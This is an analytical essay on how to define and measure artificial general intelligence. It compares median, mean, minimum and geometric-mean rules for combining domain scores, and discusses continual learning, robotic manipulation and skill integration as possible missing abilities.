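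Daniel Story objects in the discussion at Daily Nous that the argument changes its standard. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then treats counting movement among those abilities as a human-centred bias. Whether movement counts affects the median, since dropping manipulation and robotic intelligence from the OECD's nine scales would raise the median rating for late 2024 from level 2 to level 3. AI would still be below human level on all seven remaining scales, so it wouldn't have counted as AGI under a median rule at that time.

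Other replies concern what intelligence is. Tim Maudlin argues that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any written test without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers also matters. If he is right, even a machine at human level in every subfield might lack intelligence, so his objection applies to any criterion based on performance and gives no reason to prefer the median to the maximum. Will Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another and to form and pursue new goals, and he complains that Chen and colleagues dismiss this too quickly. Conner's condition is more useful for choosing a criterion, because a machine could master half of the subfields and still lack these abilities.

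*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself and points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system can have some general intelligence, in that it handles many kinds of problem, without the full breadth of human ability that most definitions of AGI require.

AI systems can perform at a very high level in individual fields. Recent examples listed by Genewein and colleagues include, in mathematics, a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. In software, they list the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

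Very few people could match any of these results. But all of them are in mathematics and software, where a machine can often check its own work and try again. Most lists would count these as one or two subfields, and the median-subfield criterion gives no extra credit for exceeding human level in them. Some readers may reasonably think that the criterion overlooks how much AI can already do. That is an argument for measuring AI's effects directly, but it doesn't show that AI has the abilities that other subfields require.

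People may also withhold the label for a long time. Chess and speech recognition once seemed to require intelligence, but many people stopped thinking so after computers mastered them. Most people could therefore come to accept that AGI exists well before the median date or well after it.

### How each possibility would change the median date

Suppose that AI, at its present pace in each subfield, would reach human level in language in 2028, AI research in 2035, vision in 2060, social interaction in 2090 and robotics in 2150.

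| If this is true | Median subfield | Last subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Each subfield keeps to its present pace | 2060 | 2150 |
| Language is AI-complete | 2028 | 2028 |
| Human-level AI research brings the rest to human level six years later | 2041 | 2041 |
| Human-level AI research speeds up only mathematics and software | 2060 | 2150 |
| People call the best language system AGI from 2028 | 2060 | 2150 |

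If AI research reached human level in 2035 and supplied the missing abilities within six years, the median would fail as a forecast of AGI. A forecaster using AI Impacts' method would predict 2060, which would be 19 years too late, because the method assumes that progress in one subfield doesn't speed up the others. The median subfield would reach human level in 2041, at the same time as the last one. The criterion would then correctly identify AGI when it arrived, but it would give little warning. In 2035, AI research would be only the second of five subfields to reach human level, and the count would give it no more weight than language.

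An AI-complete subfield would cause the same kind of error. But AI research could plausibly produce the other abilities, and none of the subfields that machines mastered early turned out to contain them. Calling a system AGI in 2028 would change only how the word is used, since vision, social interaction and robotics would still reach human level on the same dates.

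## Whether a missing ability rules out general intelligence

A system could reach human level in half the subfields of AI and still not be generally intelligent, if it lacked an ability that nothing else could replace. The median would not reveal such a gap, because it does not depend on which subfields the system is weak in.

Few abilities are obviously necessary for general intelligence. Blind people and people who can't move their hands are generally intelligent, so it is hard to defend vision or the ability to handle objects as a requirement, although a machine without them couldn't do everything a human can. Much of the argument since 2025 has been about continual learning, which is easier to defend as a requirement.

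### Learning after training

Continual learning is the ability to gain knowledge and skill from experience while keeping what one already has. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of this ability in AI agents, gives a general form for it. A learner has parameters $\theta$ and a state $s$ that it keeps outside them, such as saved notes. An update rule $U$ uses each batch of experience $e$ to revise one or both:

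$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

People keep what they learn by remembering it and by writing it down. A language model by itself does neither. Its developer trains it, freezes its parameters and gives everyone the same copy. The model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and over a long session this can look a lot like learning. But the next session begins with the same parameters and an empty window.

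Developers could keep training a model on each day's experience, but this tends to damage its existing abilities. Researchers found in 1989 that when they trained a neural network on one task after another, the later training overwrote knowledge stored in the same weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Replaying old examples or protecting the most important weights reduces it.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated their work 5 out of 10, and his main complaint was that it didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. A model might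 start to make good suggestions four paragraphs into an essay, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. He concluded that AI might do many parts of a job tolerably but couldn't work as an employee, and that if progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

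Patel later put the point as a dilemma, in an essay that a forum reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a company that expected models to learn on the job in three years might still pay to teach them Excel now, because customers would pay for the skill in the meantime.

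Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the same gap in Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy compares a model's parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and its context window to working memory. By Patel's figures, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text stores about 0.07 bits per token in its parameters. Its working memory takes about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. This detailed memory is temporary, and the model has no process for moving experience from it into the parameters, which last. Karpathy thinks people have such a process, probably during sleep. He imagines a model that goes over what happened, writes itself practice material, and trains a small set of extra weights for each user.

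Patel asked whether continual learning might emerge on its own if training rewarded models for remembering things across sessions, as learning within a session had emerged from predicting text. Karpathy doubted it, and expected that fixing this and several other gaps, including poor computer use, would take about a decade. He based that figure on his experience of how earlier predictions in the field had turned out, so it isn't an estimate for continual learning in particular.

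Both men were asking what it would take for AI to do the work of an employee or intern, which is a different question from whether it is intelligent. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new memories of facts and events after an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Two years later he scored above average on an intelligence test, and he could hold a conversation and solve puzzles. It would be strange to deny that he was generally intelligent, yet he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

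The comparison is imperfect, because Molaison had 27 years of ordinary learning behind him and could still improve at physical skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. But a language model has also learned a great deal before its parameters stop changing, so his case suggests that a system can think intelligently without continual learning but can't do everything a human can. *A Definition of AGI* includes continual learning under long-term memory storage, one of the ten domains it requires for AGI, and GPT-5 scored zero in that domain.

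### What the tests of 2026 found

A capable model may do well on a sequence of tasks without learning anything along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting afresh on every problem. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}.$$

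A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has covered 15 of the 60 missing points, a gain of 25%. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database that has obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that learns these conventions needs fewer queries for each new question. Halfway through, the tables are renamed, and the agent has to discard what no longer applies.

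The best of 12 combinations of model and memory method gained 25.4% on average over six such tasks. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. In a task about disease studies, no system found the underlying pattern, although experts had judged it learnable.

Those models are now several versions old. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer ones on longer tasks. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each made up of five assignments, with later ones drawing on earlier ones. One task starts with a chip team asking what an upgrade would cost and ends with a notice to customers about faults in chips already on sale. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

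These figures understate the agents' ability. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. An agent that passed 76% of the levels it attempted would pass only about 47% of all levels and finish about 25% of the ladders, which is close to the real result. A submission also fails if it misses any of its criteria, which average 27 per level, so many of the failures could be small mistakes in mostly correct work. The pass rate also combines learning with skill at the assignments, while Asawa and colleagues' measure separates the two.

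Neither test changed the models' parameters. Research on changing them has had encouraging but limited results. Inc. Russia reports on a method from Georgia Tech called Synapse, which trains a model on artificial news articles and questions about events it has never seen. In an invented world of elections, storms and football matches, one model answered 74% of questions correctly, against 63% with one of the best alternative methods. But it sometimes got exact figures such as wind speeds wrong, and looking them up in a database still worked better.

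The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its own parameters and raised its score on mathematics problems by up to 6.6 percentage points. Continual learning would require such gains to build on one another, but these didn't, because every session began from the original parameters. The result comes from one family of models, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

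### Handling objects

Robotic manipulation has lagged for longer. Aaron Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping was among the lowest that Hanson collected, though Dollar also told him that progress had noticeably accelerated. Jeff Legault saw robotics as a whole accelerate only in the five years before 2016. In late 2024, the OECD still rated manipulation at only level 2 of 5.

One likely reason for the lag is a shortage of data. The 15 trillion tokens in Patel's example come to roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 750 million hours to read. A thousand robots running nonstop would need about 86 years to gather as many hours of experience. An hour of handling objects may well teach more than an hour of reading, and robots can also practise in simulation, but nobody has a collection of physical data comparable to the internet to train them on.

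Practice in one place also doesn't prepare a robot for everywhere else. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) gives the example of a robot that practises for millions of steps and then encounters different lighting or an object lighter than expected. Wang and her colleagues developed a way for a robot's world model, which predicts the results of its actions, to adjust to such changes during planning. Human-level manipulation may therefore depend partly on continual learning, so the same missing ability could be holding back both subfields.

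*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a sensible reason to ignore a weak motor or a clumsy gripper, but a person operating a robot remotely can often do housework that the robot can't do under its own program. At least part of the weakness is therefore in the program's perception and control, which are closer to the mind than to the motor. Excluding manipulation because of the hardware excludes this part too. The definition could also be met while robots still can't change a tyre, whereas HLMI and full automation of labor could not.

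### Subfields that did not yet exist

Continual learning and manipulation at least have researchers who can say how far each has progressed, but both surveys left little room for newer subfields. Hanson wanted people to use a twenty-year-old definition of their field, so someone who answered in 2012 was using the 1992 definition of AI. The 2016 survey also favoured established areas, because it asked about the area each respondent had worked in for longest.

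Such a list can omit an important ability, as both surveys' lists do with in-context learning. In 2020, researchers found that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, without changing its parameters. This allowed one model to attempt translation, summarising and many other tasks that had each needed a separately trained program. Later agents rely on the same ability whenever they read their own notes.

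AI Impacts worried that subfields that don't exist yet could delay AGI past the median date. In-context learning seems to have done the opposite by speeding up other subfields. Deep learning is a similar case. Karpathy recalls that when he took it up at the University of Toronto, it was a small niche that most AI researchers ignored. New subfields can move the date in either direction, and an extrapolation from older subfields can't account for them.

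Continual learning in language agents is a recent research topic. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes five benchmarks for it, all from 2025 or 2026, and adds another in which agents carry out a series of machine-learning experiments. The closest entry on AI Impacts' 2016 list is "online learning", in which a program makes predictions and updates itself as data arrives. *Continual Learning Exam* treats online learning as a learning setting that doesn't by itself require a program to keep useful knowledge and apply it later. A 2016 respondent could therefore have reported good progress in online learning without considering the ability that Patel found missing.

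Many researchers think that something is missing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 presidential panel report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence of doubt among academics, but researchers at AI companies might have answered differently, and "current approaches" have changed since then. The result also doesn't show that the missing piece belongs to a new subfield, because some respondents may expect it to come from planning or robotics, which are decades old.

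*unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that researchers would have to solve before AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If all six are required, AGI can't arrive until the last of them is solved. According to the post, language models have made no progress on any of them. This is hard to reconcile with in-context learning, since learning a task from a few examples is a form of data efficiency. Researchers are already working on all six problems, but AGI might also require an ability that nobody has thought of, which no such list could include.

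### Combining separate skills

Even human-level performance in every subfield might not amount to general intelligence, because the survey's definition allows a different program for each subfield. Suppose a care home has three excellent programs. One detects falls on camera, another writes reports, and the third plans the staff's work. Residents fall most often just after someone has mopped the corridor, and moving the mopping to the night shift would prevent many of the falls. A good manager would notice this within a month. None of the programs would, because the fall data and the staff schedule are in separate programs that don't share information.

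Connecting specialised programs one pair at a time takes a lot of work, because 42 programs make 861 pairs, and the useful connections may involve three or four programs at once. A system also has to recognise which skill a situation requires, and this is harder when nobody has labelled the problem.

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a reason to think that separate programs could still be enough. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each designed for a limited task. He called the mature form "comprehensive AI services". One service would develop new services, so when people needed something that no existing program could do, the collection could produce a program for it. General intelligence would belong to the collection as a whole, rather than to a single agent that learns, plans and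 pursues goals in every domain, as in the picture that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made well known.

On Drexler's view, the care home's problem is simple to solve, because someone can order a service that looks for patterns in falls and schedules. But someone must first suspect that there is a pattern. This solution also makes developing new services a required ability. Without that ability, a collection of services that had reached human level in half of the subfields would be a large set of tools. A smaller collection that could develop new services might soon cover the remaining subfields.

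General-purpose models have made the contrast less clear. The same language model can now translate a letter, write a program and plan a journey, and it can usually identify which of these a person wants. Programs that communicate in text also need only one connection each, to the model, so 42 connections can replace 861. In these respects the models resemble the single agent. However, companies mostly use them as services, running many copies that each have narrow instructions and stop when their task is finished.

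Karpathy's experience suggests that the order of development matters. At OpenAI he worked on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on language models, which can already interpret much of what is on the page. Karpathy thinks people tried several times to build the complete agent too early.

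Knowledge can also pass between quite different skills, within limits. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a model, RT-2, on images and text from the web and on records of robots' movements. When someone asked for the extinct animal, a robot controlled by the model picked up a toy dinosaur, although the movement records contained nothing about extinction. But the model learned no new movements from the web, so its manual skills still had to come from the robot data.

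That example is three years old, but doubts about transfer persist. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, a model could have every skill an unfamiliar problem requires and still fail to combine them.

### The weakest-link argument

Economists have a precise way of describing how one weak part can limit a whole. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, the value of a product depends on the quality $q_i$ of each task that goes into it, multiplied together:

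$$Y \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i.$$

If a product takes ten tasks, workers do each one with a quality of 0.99, and these qualities multiply, the product's quality is 0.90. If the quality of one task falls to 0.5, the product's quality falls to 0.46, and perfecting the other nine tasks raises it only to 0.5.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply a related idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They combine the amounts $X_i$ of different tasks in a formula that can be written for $n$ equally important tasks as

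$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is below zero, more of one task is a poor substitute for another. With $\rho=-1$ and ten tasks that each start at 1, if machines raise nine of them to 1,000, output rises only to 9.9. Raising the nine to a million brings output to just under 10, which it can't pass until the tenth task improves. Growth may therefore depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however fast the others advance.

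*A Definition of AGI* makes a similar argument about minds. It compares intelligence to an engine, whose weakest components limit its horsepower however good the others are. On this view, poor memory storage could hold back a model that already excels at mathematics and writing, and further progress in those domains would add little.

The analogy has an important limit, because an economy can give the tenth task to people. In the example, automating the other nine raises output nearly tenfold. A machine that has to work unaided produces nothing under either formula if one ability is at zero. The same missing ability can therefore prevent AGI while hardly reducing AI's economic effects.

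The formulas also assume that abilities are poor substitutes for one another, which is the point in dispute. If $\rho$ is 1 instead of $-1$, nine tasks at 1,000 and one at zero give an output of 900. Which value is more realistic depends on the work. Changing a tyre takes vision and hands, and mathematical skill can't replace either, but a mathematician with a poor memory can look up a theorem. Economists can estimate $\rho$ from how firms respond to changes in prices and wages, but nobody has a comparable estimate for abilities within a mind. The weakest-link argument therefore shows what would follow if an ability were required, but not whether any ability is required.

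### Tools, notes and long contexts

People often make up for weak abilities with tools and references. Nobody expects an accountant to multiply seven-digit numbers without a calculator, or a doctor to remember every dose. If an AI system can make up for a missing ability with notes, search and a long context, then AGI doesn't require that ability.

There is good evidence that notes can help. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed parameters stored the outcomes of its work and the corrections it received. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on its first attempt 2.6 times as often as with a fixed set of reference documents. The agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. One model could use another model's notes, which Patel's saxophone students could not do.

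Some people think good design will make up for the lack of continual learning. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, replied to Patel that his complaints apply only to people who aren't using the technology fully, and that a hundred hours of tinkering wasn't much. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Mark Girolami, the company's chief scientist, sees the problem mainly as a matter of how companies design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily as a basic limit of the models. His company is developing a separate model that learns how an organisation works and adds this knowledge to prompts, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

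*A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they can give a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts stand in for long-term memory, but they take a lot of compute, can overload a model's attention, and don't extend to work that takes weeks. Searching a database stands in for reliable recall, but retrieving a fact is different from learning from experience. Patel, for example, reports that Claude Code periodically condensed a long session into a summary and often then undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

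Asawa and colleagues' results support this criticism of notes, and lack of effort doesn't easily explain them, since the tests included several dedicated memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with its full history in context but 18.2% when it had to maintain its own notes. One system that kept a playbook of past lessons gained only 8.6% and cost about $63 a run, while a cheaper model with its full history gained 16.4% for under $8. Stored memories often made performance worse, because agents generalised from accidents or kept trusting outdated facts.

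In the same tests, long contexts did best while the whole history fitted in the window. But the tests ran to tens of problems, and a job lasts much longer. An agent that reads and writes 25,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token window in 40 hours, about one working week. It would then have to summarise or discard something, and would run into the problem Patel described. A window ten times longer would delay this until the end of the tenth week, probably at a much higher cost.

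Patel's own standard would be a fairer test than any of these. He asks whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. The human would be free to keep notes, so the AI should be too. If the AI did as well, it would hardly matter whether its knowledge was in its parameters or in a file. A group of subfields could then be enough for AGI without continual learning in the narrower sense of changing parameters. The test would also have to include work that is hard to put into words, because notes are likely to help a programmer more than a saxophonist, and a system could pass in one occupation and fail in another.

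## Rules for combining scores across domains

A system can have a high median score even if it lacks an ability entirely, but other ways of combining scores take the gap into account. The best-known scores for comparing these methods come from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. The paper's standard for AGI is a well-educated adult.

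Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, which they divide among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people think, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. Only a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI.

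The table gives each domain score as a percentage of the points available in that domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 loses points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | Half of the points for culture |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | Most tasks with images or sound |
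| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | Visual reasoning, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 30 | 30 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |

The mean of the ten scores is 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, is 25 for GPT-4 and 50 for GPT-5. Both averages roughly doubled in two years. The minimum stayed at 0, although the mathematics score rose from 40 to 100 and the reasoning score from 0 to 70.

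GPT-5 is now more than a year old, but the official web page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026. The definition also specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone may grade a system using the best tests available, so two people could give the same model different totals. The scores are more useful for seeing how the rules work than for judging today's AI.

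*GIM* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus, but uses a different test with seven cognitive categories. Models that were strong overall were strong in most categories. But this result compares models with one another rather than with people, so it can't show whether the gaps in the table have closed.

### A system that passes the median

The median-subfield criterion requires a median score of 100, which means scoring 100 in at least six of the ten domains. GPT-5 does so in two. The shortest route to six would be to reach 100 in general knowledge, reasoning, auditory processing and one of the three domains now at 40. The system would then have a median of 100 and a mean of 71, with speed still at 30 and memory storage still at 0. It would meet the criterion for human-level AI even though it couldn't remember what a colleague had told it the day before.

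AI may go through such a stage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who co-authored the definition, and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close the remaining gaps in every domain except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. If they are right, and the breakthrough comes last, a system will reach 100 in nine domains while storage is still at 0, giving it a median of 100 and a mean of 90.

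Khoja and Hiscott's case for ordinary engineering is stronger in some domains than in others. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%, so another improvement of the same size would close the gap. On IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They expect progress there mainly because general improvements in AI tend to help with many tests at once.

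"A Definition of AGI" also traces several of GPT-5's low scores to weak vision. Models do 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when someone describes the puzzles in words, which suggests that they can reason about the patterns but don't see them well. If better vision gave GPT-5 full marks for visual processing, induction and visual working memory, its mean would rise from 57 to 68, but its median would rise from 50 to 80. The median would rise so much mostly because visual processing and working memory, which both start at 40, would rise to 100 and 70. A single improvement that raises scores in several domains can therefore bring a system most of the way to the median criterion.

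### When the mean and the minimum agree

Requiring a mean of 100 is the same as requiring 100 in every domain, as long as no domain can score more than 100. If one score were below 100, another would have to be above 100 to make up for it. The weights don't matter at this threshold, provided that every domain has some weight. Without the cap, a system that scored 1,000 in mathematics and 0 in everything else would also have a mean of 100 if mathematics had a tenth of the total weight.

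The mean and the minimum therefore give the same date for AGI and differ only as measures of progress towards it. Below 100, the mean still limits how bad the worst domain can be. With $n$ equally weighted domains and a mean of $m$, the lowest score is at least

$$100 - n(100 - m).$$

If ten domains are each scored from 0 to 100, a mean of 99 guarantees at least 90 in every domain and a mean of 95 guarantees at least 50, but a mean of 90 is possible with a zero in one domain.

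In Khoja and Hiscott's forecast, Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this estimate. A system could pass that threshold while missing nearly half of the points for memory storage. A threshold below 100 is practical, since one badly worded question could keep a real AGI at 99, but it makes the forecast's target easier to meet than the definition of AGI it uses.

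Using the mean to measure progress treats a point in any domain as equally valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing every domain score alongside the total, and say that other weights could be reasonable.

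*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) shows how different those weights can be. Its generality score also draws on CHC theory but uses five domains: quantitative reasoning, fluid reasoning, visual abilities, language, and sensing and moving. Sensing and moving counts for half the total because the paper's authors consider the body central to human cognition. A system with full marks in the other four domains and none in this one would score 50%, compared with 80% under equal weights. Its median domain score would be 100%. Under *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out movement, a similar system could have a perfect score.

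### Limiting how far strengths offset weaknesses

Another approach is to choose a rule between the mean and the minimum. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the mean lets exceptional ability in some domains hide a complete failure in others. He uses a family of averages called generalised means. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an exponent $p$ other than zero,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

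This is the formula that Aghion, Jones and Jones use to combine tasks in an economy, with $p$ in place of $\rho$. The exponent sets the degree of compensation, which is how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. At $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, $(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n)^{1/n}$, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$ it approaches the minimum.

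If a system scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another, the arithmetic mean is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50, the harmonic mean ($p=-1$) is 40, and the minimum is 25. If it scored 62.5 in both domains, all four rules would give 62.5. Lowering $p$ therefore reduces the combined score only when the domain scores differ.

Fourati rejects the minimum as a measure of progress because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. Rather than pick one exponent, he averages the results over all exponents from $-1$ to 1:

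$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. His figures use an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which totaled 58 instead of 57, but the difference has little effect.

The zero for memory storage has a large effect. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so one zero would make the result zero, whatever the other nine scores were. For exponents below zero, the formula would divide by zero. Fourati avoids both problems by replacing every zero with $10^{-6}$, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With the current scores it is 15%. Replacing zero with 0.01 instead would make it 39%.

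The table below compares the rules using the current scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and includes the two imaginary systems described above.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Six domains at 100, storage at 0 | Nine domains at 100, storage at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 | 57 | 71 | 90 |
| Median | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric mean, zeros replaced by 0.01 | 9 | 39 | 47 | 63 |
| Geometric mean, zeros replaced by $10^{-6}$ | 0 | 15 | 19 | 25 |
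| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one of the ten domains scores zero, each further tenfold cut in the value that replaces it lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, so a small enough replacement can make the result arbitrarily low. Fourati describes the replacement as a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor, but the tests award whole points out of ten in each domain and can't detect a millionth of human ability. If anything, 0.01 is a more realistic noise floor. His formula is also inconsistent with his published result of 16%. The formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and a floor of $10^{-6}$ on that scale would give about 10%, while 16% fits a scale from 0 to 1.

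The averaged score has the same weakness. A floor of 0.01 would raise it to about 36% for GPT-5 and 12% for GPT-4. GPT-5 scores roughly three times as high as GPT-4 with either floor, so the comparison between the two models depends much less on the floor than the figure of 24% does. The averaged score also depends on the range of exponents. When a model scores zero in a domain, exponents below zero contribute almost nothing, so Fourati's average is roughly half what it would be with only exponents from 0 to 1.

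The geometric mean also exaggerates the first gain above zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 1, its geometric mean would jump from 15 to 39. Going from 1 to 30 would take far more work but add only another 15 points. Fourati shows that raising storage to 30 greatly improves the averaged score, and treats this as evidence that modest gains in the weakest domain matter disproportionately, but much of the improvement would come from no longer having a zero.

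As outside support, he notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its score of about 6% on a difficult reasoning test. These matches are weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. Easier puzzles would have raised GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2 without making the model more general.

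Fourati also applies geometric means inside each domain, which lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on its general competence. But most of the drop in reasoning comes from adaptation, an ability worth one of the domain's ten points, on which GPT-5 scores zero. Fourati puts a floor under scores to keep the formula from breaking down, and with a floor of 0.01 the reasoning score would be 48. An upper bound shouldn't depend so much on that constant.

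Still, Fourati's objection to the mean doesn't depend on these numbers. It is hard to know how far strength in one domain should make up for weakness in another. He cites evidence that people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, and that limits on working memory can hold back reasoning. The first finding is about differences between people, and doesn't show what happens to a mind that lacks one ability. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories, is closer to that case. A person with nothing for memory storage and full marks in the other nine domains would score 90 by the mean and 38 by Fourati's average. Someone asking whether that person is intelligent would probably find 38 too low, while an employer who needed them to work alone might find 90 much too high.

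### One domain or two

All of these rules depend somewhat on the list of domains, and the minimum and the geometric mean can depend on it a great deal. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains back to a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-authored the definition. The definition omits six physical or sensory abilities on McGrew's list, such as smell and touch, and has two entries for storing and retrieving long-term memories where his list has one.

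If the two memory domains were merged, GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40 would average to 20. With nine domains instead of ten, every summary score would rise without any improvement in GPT-5's memory: the mean from 57 to 61, the median from 50 to 60, the minimum from 0 to 20, and the geometric mean from 15 to 54.

A strict rule will miss failures it should catch if its list of domains is too coarse. The definition's ten domain scores are averages, so a system could have a respectable score in auditory processing with no sense of rhythm. This doesn't matter at the threshold for AGI, because a score of 100 in a domain requires full marks for every ability in it.

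### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not combine scores across domains, so they do not have to choose a formula. Their March 2026 framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

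They propose to assess a system in three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be ones it can't have seen in training, and an independent group should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

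The result is a profile of ten percentiles, which gives "human level" a definite meaning that *A Definition of AGI* lacks. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including that one, for not having robust comparisons with human performance. A score of 100 under that definition means mastering everything in the tests, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is a higher standard than having a college degree. Probably few adults would reach it in all ten domains, whereas half of the people in Burnell and colleagues' sample are above the median in any one faculty by construction.

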